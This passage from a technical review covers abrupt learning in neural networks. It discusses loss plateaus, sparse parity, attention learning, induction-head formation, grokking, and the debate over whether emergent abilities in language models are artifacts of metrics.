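| 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 2.2 |

Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau but don't change the jump. The plateau occurs because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so two tiny weights hardly move. If both are exactly zero, they never move, but any small positive values eventually grow. A model with a single weight has no plateau. It follows dw/dt = s − w, so it learns fastest at the start and gets halfway to s after 0.7 units of time.

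Whether training appears to plateau also depends on the quantity measured. Starting from 10⁻⁸, w grows a millionfold in the first 6.9 units of time, while the loss falls by only 2%. The logarithm of w rises linearly throughout this period, so it is a simple progress measure.

The equation depends on the data only through s, which is the same for training and test data when the data are always fresh. If a larger network has several relationships to learn, it learns those with a larger s sooner, which can produce a series of plateaus and drops. Saxe and colleagues derived these results for linear networks. In one simulated task, a nonlinear network followed the predicted curves reasonably well, though they caution that this probably depends on the task. The general idea goes back to at least 2000, when Fukumizu and Amari attributed plateaus to points where the gradient vanishes, according to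 *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026).

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) speculate that something similar happens in any mechanism whose parts are useful only together. At first, improving one part hardly lowers the loss. As each part develops, the gradients on the others get stronger, so they all develop faster.

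### Finding the bits that matter

On harder tasks, the useful part of the gradient can itself be tiny. An example is sparse parity, the task Barak and colleagues used, which requires finding the few relevant bits in a random string. Each string has n bits, written as +1 or −1, and its label is the product of k of them. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits. The product of any wrong set matches the label exactly half the time, so even a set that is wrong by only one bit gives no clue to the right one.

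Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits, with k from 2 to 4. With a suitable step size, the networks solved the task in at least a fifth of trials, although transformers and the smallest networks needed larger batches. In most cases, the error stayed near 50% for a long time, then dropped quickly. The waiting time grew roughly as n^O(k), where n is the length of the string and the exponent is at most proportional to k. This growth is close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of methods that learn from noisy averages over examples. If the exponent were exactly k, doubling the length of the string would multiply the wait by 8 for k = 3 and by 16 for k = 4.

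One might suppose that the network wanders at random until it happens on the right bits. Several observations count against this:

- A blind search through the possible weights should take a time that grows exponentially with n, however few bits matter.
- Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials no network finished much sooner than the median.
- Networks with the same starting weights took similar times even when they trained on different examples.
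- A wider network would make more guesses at once and finish sooner, but beyond a certain width, extra units brought little or no speedup. The widest networks had three million.

Barak and colleagues instead found a weak signal in the gradient from the first step. The signal can be seen in a single unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and training rewards outputs that correlate with the label y. The push on weight i is then the average of y·xᵢ, counting only strings in which most bits are +1. Since y is a product of k bits, y·xᵢ is also a product of bits. If bit i is one of the k, it appears twice and cancels, leaving k − 1 bits; otherwise the product has k + 1 bits. Products of fewer bits correlate more strongly with whether most bits are +1, so the weights on the relevant bits get a stronger push. These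 correlations are called Fourier coefficients, and Barak and colleagues call the difference between them a Fourier gap.

For example, with n = 31 and k = 2, the size of the push is about 0.072 on the two relevant weights and 0.0025 on the others. With k = 4, the sizes are only 0.0025 and 0.0003. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so finding four bits takes about a thousand times as many examples as finding two. In general, the difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1).

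The proof that a full network learns this way requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and batches so large that the relevant bits stand out after one step. In practice, networks also learned from one example at a time. To explain the plateau, Barak and colleagues analyzed an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums, each computed from a separate block of bits. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the k − 1 others, much as in the two-weight model. They proved that under gradient flow, which has no randomness during training, the share of training time with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the strings get longer, provided k is 3 or more.

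In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training shows progress during the plateau. It grows steadily, and faster than when a network trains on pure noise. The loss starts to fall only when the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones. But very wide networks whose units raise their input to the power k had no plateau when the batches were large, and their error declined steadily from the start.

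### Learning where to look

In Gopalani and Hu's modulo-17 addition task, the slow part of training is learning where to attend. Each sequence contains 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, a separator and 16 answers. The first answer copies the first number, and each later answer is the sum of two neighboring numbers, modulo 17. The transformer's single attention head has to find the right two numbers for each sum. Gopalani and Hu simplified attention by removing softmax, the usual normalizing step, because earlier work had attributed plateaus to it. They also left out weight decay.

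During the plateau, the network soon learns to copy the first number correctly, which Gopalani and Hu call a partial solution. They found partial solutions in several other tasks. A network trained to add numbers of up to four digits first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. A network trained to rearrange a sequence according to instructions first reproduced the right items in the wrong order.

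The rest of the output is repetitive. Within about 50 training steps, around 80% of the answers match the next one, compared with about 6% in correct sequences. The network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position, also become nearly parallel. Excluding the first answer, their average cosine similarity rises to about 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Neither effect is present before training. The similarity arises in the attention layer, since the hidden states are still distinct just before it.

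Gopalani and Hu tracked attention with a progress measure:

attention progress = attention to the relevant positions / total attention.

This rises from near 0 to near 0.8 over the course of training. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but attention progress increased noticeably and the repetition and similarity were already declining. To test whether attention determines the length of the plateau, they changed it directly:

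| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the relevant positions by 10 from the start | Shorter plateau; similarity peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | Longer plateau, with more repetition |
| Start with fully trained attention and embeddings, and keep them fixed | No significant plateau |
| Start with fully trained embeddings or a fully trained feed-forward layer, and keep them fixed | Plateau remains |

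These results are good evidence that slow learning of attention causes the plateau in this task. The repetition and the parallel hidden states are probably side effects. A transformer trained only to repeat the first number has no loss plateau, so these networks seem to learn repetitive output most easily before they have learned attention.

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. The two-weight model fits only partly if one weight stands for attention and the other for the layers after it. In that model, starting either weight at its final value removes the plateau, but in the experiments only starting with trained attention does. One possible reason is that attention scores depend on the product of two sets of trained weights, the key and query weights. Attention could then have its own plateau even when the rest of the network is already trained.

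Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a sparse parity task. It received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the input bits. The loss fell in sudden steps, and at each step the model learned a single output bit. In the step they examined most closely, two attention heads went from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the right bits. When the researchers biased attention toward the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

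### Language models and matrix completion

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same signs in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They had each model generate eight tokens for each of 100 test questions and compared the last layer's hidden states. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs were one repeated token, such as a line break. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, another openly available language model, had a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint (saved copy), and 0.43 at step 600.

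This shows that large models go through a similar early stage, but not that attention ends it. A model that has learned little beyond which tokens are common would also produce similar hidden states everywhere. Baherwani and colleagues provide more direct evidence about attention. For tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, they found the first checkpoint at which a Pythia model succeeded. They then imposed that checkpoint's attention patterns on the previous one, for the 16 heads that made the most difference. This brought out most of the ability early. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the rest of the model may have become ready only shortly before.

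An earlier study suggests that the other parts do matter. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) took a small version of BERT, a transformer designed to fill in missing words, and trained it to fill in missing numbers in 7 × 7 matrices. About 30% of the entries were hidden. Each entry was the sum of two products of a row value and a column value, so the visible entries contained information about the hidden ones. The network saw 256 new matrices at every step. Its loss plateaued until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply.

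During the plateau, the network copied the visible entries and gave almost exactly zero for the hidden ones. When the researchers replaced the marker for a hidden entry with the number 0.44, the network copied that too. Its average squared error on hidden entries was 0.22, about the same as always answering zero. Making every attention head attend evenly didn't change this error. After the drop, the error was about 0.013, and the same change raised it back to 0.22. The network therefore began to depend on attention only when it stopped merely copying.

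At step 4,000, however, giving the network the attention weights from the end of training didn't help. One likely reason, Gopalani and colleagues found, is that the positional embeddings, which encode where each number sits in the matrix, began to group by column only after the drop. The embeddings of the numbers themselves were already close to their final arrangement before it.

They also retrained one component at a time while keeping the others fixed at their final values. The number embeddings and the feed-forward layers learned without a plateau. Attention still plateaued, and the positional embeddings took until almost step 40,000 to learn, much longer than the whole network took to train. Already trained components can apparently slow the learning of the remaining one, perhaps because it has to match one particular arrangement instead of developing together with them.

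### Comparison with grokking

| | Plateau on fresh data | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss during the wait | Stuck at a high value | Close to zero |
| Test performance during the wait | Same as training performance | Far below training performance |
| What the network has already learned | Easy parts of the task | The training answers, and sometimes an easy part of the rule |
| Hidden progress | Attention or the relevant weights | The mechanism that computes the rule |
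| What shortens the wait | Help with attention | More data and, usually, more weight decay |

Grokking and these loss plateaus both involve a slow component whose improvement is hidden at first, but it isn't always the same component. Slow number embeddings delayed generalization in the addition networks of Liu and colleagues, whereas number embeddings were among the fastest components in matrix completion. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the slow component in grokking is feature learning in general. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) report in *Grokfast* that they sped up grokking more than 50-fold by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. Like the attention experiments, this shortens the wait by strengthening a slow process.

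These parallels suggest that grokking is a plateau with memorization added. The network would take a long time to learn the rule in any case, but with a limited training set it can lower its training loss in the meantime by memorizing the examples.

The best evidence for this comes from Nanda and colleagues, who trained small transformers on three tasks: adding five-digit numbers, continuing repeated sequences, and finding the one token of a special kind in a sequence. With fresh data, the loss dropped sharply in all three, and training and test loss coincided. In the repeated-sequence task, the drop came when induction heads formed. With only 700 examples for addition, or 512 for the other tasks, the networks grokked instead. Barak and colleagues likewise turned their plateau into grokking by training on a small, fixed set of bit strings with weight decay. Conversely, when Nanda and colleagues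 used at least 60% of the table for addition modulo 113, the delay between the drops in training and test loss disappeared, but both drops were still sharp.

Memorization probably does more than hide the plateau, though. Suppose the two-weight model can also store a correction m for its training examples. The equation for the rule then becomes

dw/dt = 2w(s − w − m).

If memorization quickly provides 99% of the answer, only 1% of the error remains to drive the growth of w, so w grows about 100 times more slowly and the wait is longer. Weight decay can restore some of that error by shrinking m. This is only an illustration, but it could explain why Gopalani and Hu's transformer needed no weight decay to leave its plateau, while the modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without weight decay or dropout.

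If this account is right, grokking should occur only when memorizing is faster than learning the rule, which fits the results of Song and Ye. In their transformers, memorizing random answers took about 12e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers fill. That is about 37 epochs if they fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 if they fill half, so a small network can have time to learn the rule first. Song and Ye measured how long the rule takes to learn on the same limited data, not on fresh data, and they note that memorization may have affected those measurements.

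A plateau and limited data don't guarantee grokking either. On addition modulo 401, Nanda and colleagues' networks memorized and never generalized when trained on 5% or 10% of the addition table, and generalized immediately when trained on 20%. Grokking requires a dataset small enough to memorize quickly but large enough that training eventually favors the rule over memorization, as the circuit-efficiency account also implies.

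Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a different explanation that doesn't require memorization. They trained three-layer linear networks to learn two features, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty can make the total loss rise when the network begins to learn a feature, even if the loss would be lower once the feature is learned. This rise is a barrier that traps the network until random variation between batches pushes it over. The two-weight model has no such barrier, and its weights grow without noise.

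From a random start, their network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When they started it with only one feature learned, it took about 5,500 epochs. In another run, with just 25 training examples, training error was lower than test error for about 1,500 epochs, and then both fell abruptly. This linear network couldn't memorize its noisy training data, so its training error never got close to zero. The run isn't grokking as defined here, but it shows that a gap between training and test error can close late and suddenly without a memorizing solution.

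When Ersoy and Wiesner reduced the step size, the waiting time rose steeply, as they had predicted for escape by noise. Smaller steps also slow learning in general, which may account for part of the increase. The modular-addition networks of Truong and colleagues grokked without any variation between batches, so noise can't be the general explanation. But Ersoy and Wiesner may well be right that the word "grokking" covers several mechanisms. The evidence for a plateau with memorization on top comes from small algorithmic tasks, and it may not apply to cases such as the MNIST example, where the delay depends on unusually large starting weights.

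## Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

The loss plateaus that researchers understand best come from small artificial tasks. But induction heads form abruptly in language models trained on ordinary text, and their mechanism is simple enough to study one part at a time. Researchers have trained networks with some of the parts already in place, which shows what the remaining parts need before they can form.

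### How two attention heads continue a pattern

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A and has to predict the next one. An induction head makes B more likely, because B followed the first A. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of B then encodes both B and the A before it. At the last A, the induction head attends to that position because it follows an A, and raises the logit of B.

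A standard one-layer transformer can't do this. How much attention a head gives a position depends only on what is stored at the two positions involved, and in the first layer the position of B holds no information about A. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of another two-layer mechanism in GPT-2, where the earlier head finds the position of the previous A and the later head moves one place forward from it.

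The rule works for any A and B, so it isn't a stored table of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested for induction heads with random tokens repeated in the same order. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. In a 40-layer model, some heads that passed this test also matched patterns more loosely. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one of them attended to the word whose translation came next.

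### The jump and its causes

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training. The small ones had one to six layers, some with attention only, and the larger ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They scored in-context learning as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. More than three quarters of the final score appeared during the short window in which induction heads formed. The score then stayed roughly constant, and it was about the same in two-layer models as in the largest. Larger models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which this score leaves out.

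The change also leaves a small bump in the ordinary loss curve. The curve normally flattens as training goes on, but it becomes steeper for a while during this window. One-layer models have no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

No scheduled change in the training settings seems to trigger the jump. In the small models it came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, well before the cut in weight decay at about 5 billion. The learning rate is harder to rule out, because it was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. But one-layer models had no jump, so a rising learning rate alone can't cause one.

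Particular texts don't seem to trigger the jump either. It developed in the same way when Olsson and colleagues trained small models on books alone. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential examples from earlier or later periods also worked when used in the critical window, and the heads still developed when 95% of the examples in that window were masked.

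To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that each position could blend in information from the token before it. This does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Removing heads from small attention-only models also indicated that nearly all their in-context learning came from induction heads. They graded their strongest evidence as follows:

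| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Changing the attention mechanism gives better evidence of the cause because it alters training itself. For large models, another possible explanation is that they learn at this time to combine heads from different layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms.

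Whether there is a jump also depends on what "in-context learning" means. The term often refers to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) measured this in seven Pythia models. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, around step 1,000 of 143,000, but then rose gradually until the end of training. Another type of head, the function-vector head, appeared around step 16,000 and also strengthened gradually. Induction heads may well start few-shot learning, but they don't explain its later growth.

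### Three parts that have to fit together

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies the jump in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label, so for A 0 B 1 A the answer is 0. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network had to read them from the context. With five possible labels, chance accuracy is 20%. The network first reached 50% by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there for a while, and then jumped to 99.99%.

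To find out what was holding it back, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they overwrote chosen activations with the values that a perfect version of one part of the mechanism would produce, while the rest of the network learned normally. They identified three parts:

- **Previous token:** the first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
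- **Matching:** the second-layer head compares the current character with these copies, to find the right label.
- **Copying:** the second-layer head passes that label on to the output.

| What was supplied from the start | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Only the attention pattern of the previous-token head | About the same |
| The whole previous-token part | A sharper jump, lasting about 75,000 steps |
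| Copying | A short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous token and copying | A nearly smooth decline in loss |
| Previous token and matching | A smooth decline in loss |

The plateau thus comes from having to learn several parts together. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that multiplies three quantities, an extension of the two-weight model from the previous section. If all the weights start at 0.01 and their product has to reach 1, the product gets halfway in 4.6 units of time with two weights and in about 99 with three. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about two units in both cases. Supplying one of the three parts would cut the wait to about a twentieth in this idealized case, and supplying two would remove the plateau.

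The experiments show that copying can determine when the jump happens. Researchers had paid it little attention before, because they often assumed it was easy to learn. Increasing the number of different characters delayed the jump by slowing down matching, without affecting copying. Increasing the number of labels slowed down copying, which also delayed the jump, and Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

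The clamping experiments used only one active head in the second layer. In the full network, several of the eight second-layer heads became induction heads, and removing the strongest reduced accuracy by only about 1% because the others compensated. Removing one head at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, can therefore understate how much a model depends on induction heads.

### How training finds the parts

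If neither head is useful without the other, it is unclear why gradient descent would strengthen either. Nanda and Lieberum raised this puzzle and guessed that the parts are never completely useless. An untrained head that spreads its attention evenly already passes on a little information about the previous token.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked this out for a simplified two-layer transformer. It receives N pairs of items and labels, then has to give the label of one of the items. All its weights start at zero. Muşat and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry assumptions about the data, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training. In their experiments only three of these grew large, and these correspond to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found. When only these three can change, they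 emerge in a fixed order:

1. **Copying.** Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the sequence. This includes the correct label, so passing the average to the output lowers the loss slightly. The signal is proportional to 1/N.
2. **Matching.** Each label's position already holds a faint trace of its item, because untrained attention in the first layer mixes in all earlier tokens. The second layer can start to use this trace, but the signal is only proportional to 1/N².
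3. **Previous token.** With the other two parts in place, attending to the right item lowers the loss a lot, so this part develops quickly.

The total time grows with N², so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. The analysis also fits the plateau at 50% in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, since a network that averages the labels in its context can only guess between them. In their network, however, copying was evidently not fully learned by then, because supplying it still shortened the jump.

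### When induction heads form in language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on how much text the model processes per step. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens, induction heads start to form after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) training steps.

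Doubling the length of the sequences thus reduces the number of steps by about 35%, but increases the total number of tokens by 30% because each step uses twice as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Three random seeds gave similar times, although Baherwani and colleagues found that small Pythia models learn to continue repeated sequences at widely varying times.

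Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but they span such a wide range that individual predictions can be far off. For Olsson and colleagues' small models, which processed about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192, the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, while the observed window was 1 to 3 billion. The slow rise in the models' learning rate may explain some of the gap, and their training sequences were longer than those used to fit the formula.

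The effect of sequence length seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues, who found that induction heads take longer to form when contexts are longer. But in their task, more context only adds distractors, while in ordinary text it also adds repetitions to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this benefit, together with the larger number of tokens per step, outweighs the difficulty of searching a longer context.

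Repetition also determines whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often A recurred after an earlier A B (frequency) and how often B then followed it again (reliability). Reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not at a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although both texts contain the same number of completed repetitions.

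Once formed, the ability lasts, but the heads behind it can change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three models with about a billion active parameters each. At least three strong induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in one model and by 20 to 23 billion in the other two, though the checkpoints were too far apart to show exactly when the heads formed. Of all the heads in the first and final sets of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In one model, the two strongest early heads had almost entirely stopped behaving as induction heads by the end of training.

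### Comparison with grokking

Olsson and colleagues consider grokking the closest known parallel to the induction-head jump. Nanda and Lieberum propose that grokking is this kind of abrupt change combined with limited data and regularization. The best evidence for this is the repeated-sequence task from the previous section, where limiting the data turned the abrupt formation of induction heads into grokking.

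Both changes also follow hidden progress. Xu found that in Pythia 1B, the outputs of the head that would become the top induction head were already much more varied by 0.5 billion tokens, before it attended to the right tokens. This measure isn't specific to induction, so the previous-token heads that Howe used for forecasting are a clearer early sign.

Grokking greatly improves test performance, while induction heads leave only a small bump in a language model's average loss. This difference is weak evidence against the claim that the two are one kind of event, because the average covers many tokens that induction can't help with. In a task that depends entirely on induction, the same mechanism raises accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%. Averages can even hide a jump completely. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* tracked each digit of the answer in five-digit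 addition separately, and one digit's sudden drop in loss was invisible in the overall curve because it overlapped with another's. Nanda and Lieberum speculate that the smooth loss curves of large models are sums of many such drops, but a few small tasks can't establish that.

A more important difference from grokking is that language models see each text about once, so they never reach near-perfect training accuracy by memorizing. An account of how induction heads form therefore doesn't have to explain why a network would abandon a solution that already fits its training data. In modular addition, that explanation usually involves weight decay, whereas the induction head analyzed by Muşat and colleagues forms without any regularization.

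Induction-head formation and grokking can therefore be the same kind of event only in how the circuit comes together, not in how it replaces memorization. The evidence for even this similarity is uneven. Clamping shows directly that the parts of an induction head delay each other's formation. Experiments that slowed the decoder in grokking networks are harder to interpret, because they also hindered memorization. A closer equivalent to clamping would supply one part of the addition mechanism from the start, train on fresh data, and test whether the rest forms without a plateau.

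## Emergent abilities and the argument that metrics create them

Induction heads form abruptly within a single training run, whereas emergent abilities are jumps in performance between finished models of different sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that in many cases performance improves gradually with model size, and a harsh metric makes the improvement look sudden.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

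1. As the models in a family get larger, the probability p that they get a single token right rises smoothly.
2. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has k tokens and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is about p^k.
3. A small test can't measure very low scores. With 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%.

Suppose the correct answer is five tokens long. The table compares exact match, which requires all five to be right, with the average number of wrong tokens.

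| Probability of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.002 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.17 | Practically none |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | Practically none |

Each row has one fewer wrong token than the row above, so the second column improves in equal steps. Exact match rises by about 3 percentage points, then 14, then 42. The weakest model can sometimes solve the task, but it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

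The first premise rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows. To illustrate, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss per token follow a power law, (N/c)^(−a), where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of p, exact match is then

p^k = exp(−k (N/c)^(−a)).

In this formula, requiring k tokens instead of one has the same effect as shrinking the model by a factor of k^(1/a). If a is ½, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to reach a given accuracy on five-token answers as on single tokens. On the usual logarithmic size axis, the exact-match curve therefore has the same shape as the single-token curve but lies further to the right, which can bring its flat beginning into the range of sizes that researchers test. At least in this illustration, the metric explains why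 the rise comes late better than why it is steep.

The assumption that token errors are independent is also only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would equal the per-token accuracy p, and there would be no distortion from the metric. Real tasks probably fall between this case and full independence.

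### Tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They also scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k implies.

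These results fit the argument well, but four models can't show much about the shape of a curve. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a jump between them could go unnoticed under either metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. It uses a score that is high when performance changes a lot overall but hardly changes between most neighboring model sizes. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that a researcher had labeled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

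The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics, because a common metric will account for more jumps than a rare one. Rescoring the same models gives better evidence. The LaMDA models showed jumps on several tasks under multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal probability (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest).

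Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. Transformers classified handwritten characters gradually more accurately as they grew, but a jump appeared when a model got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that metrics can create jumps, but not that metrics created the jumps in published results.

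The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the previously reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

Boaz Barak, one of the researchers behind the work on sparse parity, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion that all emergent abilities are mirages. In the Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, likewise require getting every step in a series right.

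In such tasks, p^k describes the task itself, not just strict grading. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. For someone who needs the finished result, the model becomes much more useful even though each step is only slightly more reliable.

This reply is consistent with the mechanism proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues, since the jump still comes from smooth improvement in the parts. The only disagreement is over whether the jump is important. The calculation also assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that can correct its own mistakes would do better than p^k.

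Jason Wei, who led the paper that defined emergent abilities, also defends exact match in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that if someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, only 38 is acceptable. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but in his view partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add.

Wei also answers several claims that the jumps are artifacts:

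- **Some jumps survive a softer metric.** On a task that requires transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss itself has a sharp bend. Several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit also jump at the same model size as the strict ones.
- **The logarithmic axis doesn't create the jump.** Wei redrew one of the original plots with an ordinary axis, and the rise between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still there.
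- **More model sizes would not remove the surprise.** Wei grants that the curve might look smooth if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. But performance would still be flat below some size, and the flat part would give no warning of the rise.

Wei's strongest examples are tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it improves sharply. If p rises steadily, p^k rises too, so this formula can't produce the initial decline.

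### A threshold under continuous metrics

Performance can also stay flat at first under metrics other than exact match. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on 12 datasets. They plotted performance against pretraining loss, the average loss on the text used for training, rather than against model size.

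On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. Two of these four were collections of four-option exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The other two were English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes.

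MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, enough to detect a gain of one or two percentage points over the 25% expected from guessing, so a small test set can't explain the flat stretch there. The word problems are weaker evidence, because their test sets are a tenth as large and a correct answer requires several correct steps.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also used two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect any ability to answer the questions. A model that always picks the first of four options with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of 25% has a score of 0.75:

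(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model could therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about which answers are right. Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and estimate that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had reported smooth progress. That estimate depends on a guess that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options.

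The experiment is good evidence for a threshold but not for a sudden jump, because performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. A threshold can also arise on a task with a one-token answer if producing that answer takes several skills. To answer an MMLU question, a model has to know the relevant fact and match it to the right letter. It may have learned many of the facts well before it can use the multiple-choice format.

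### Smooth averages and sudden parts

Scaling laws support the premise of smooth progress only for the average loss. The probability of getting a particular token right could still rise suddenly. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with models of up to about 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped within a limited period and then leveled off. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and together these drops reproduced the smooth curve of the average loss.

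The same pattern appeared when the amount of data or the size of the model replaced training time. The method fits an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, and the results show that the average loss is a poor guide to how a model learns any single token. The fit alone doesn't prove that the drops are abrupt, because an S-shaped curve can fall gradually as well as steeply.

A model's random seed can also affect how well it performs. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the transformers split into two groups, one that failed almost completely and one that did well. As the models got wider or deeper, the most common score jumped from near zero to a high value, but the share with at least 20% accuracy mostly grew more gradually.

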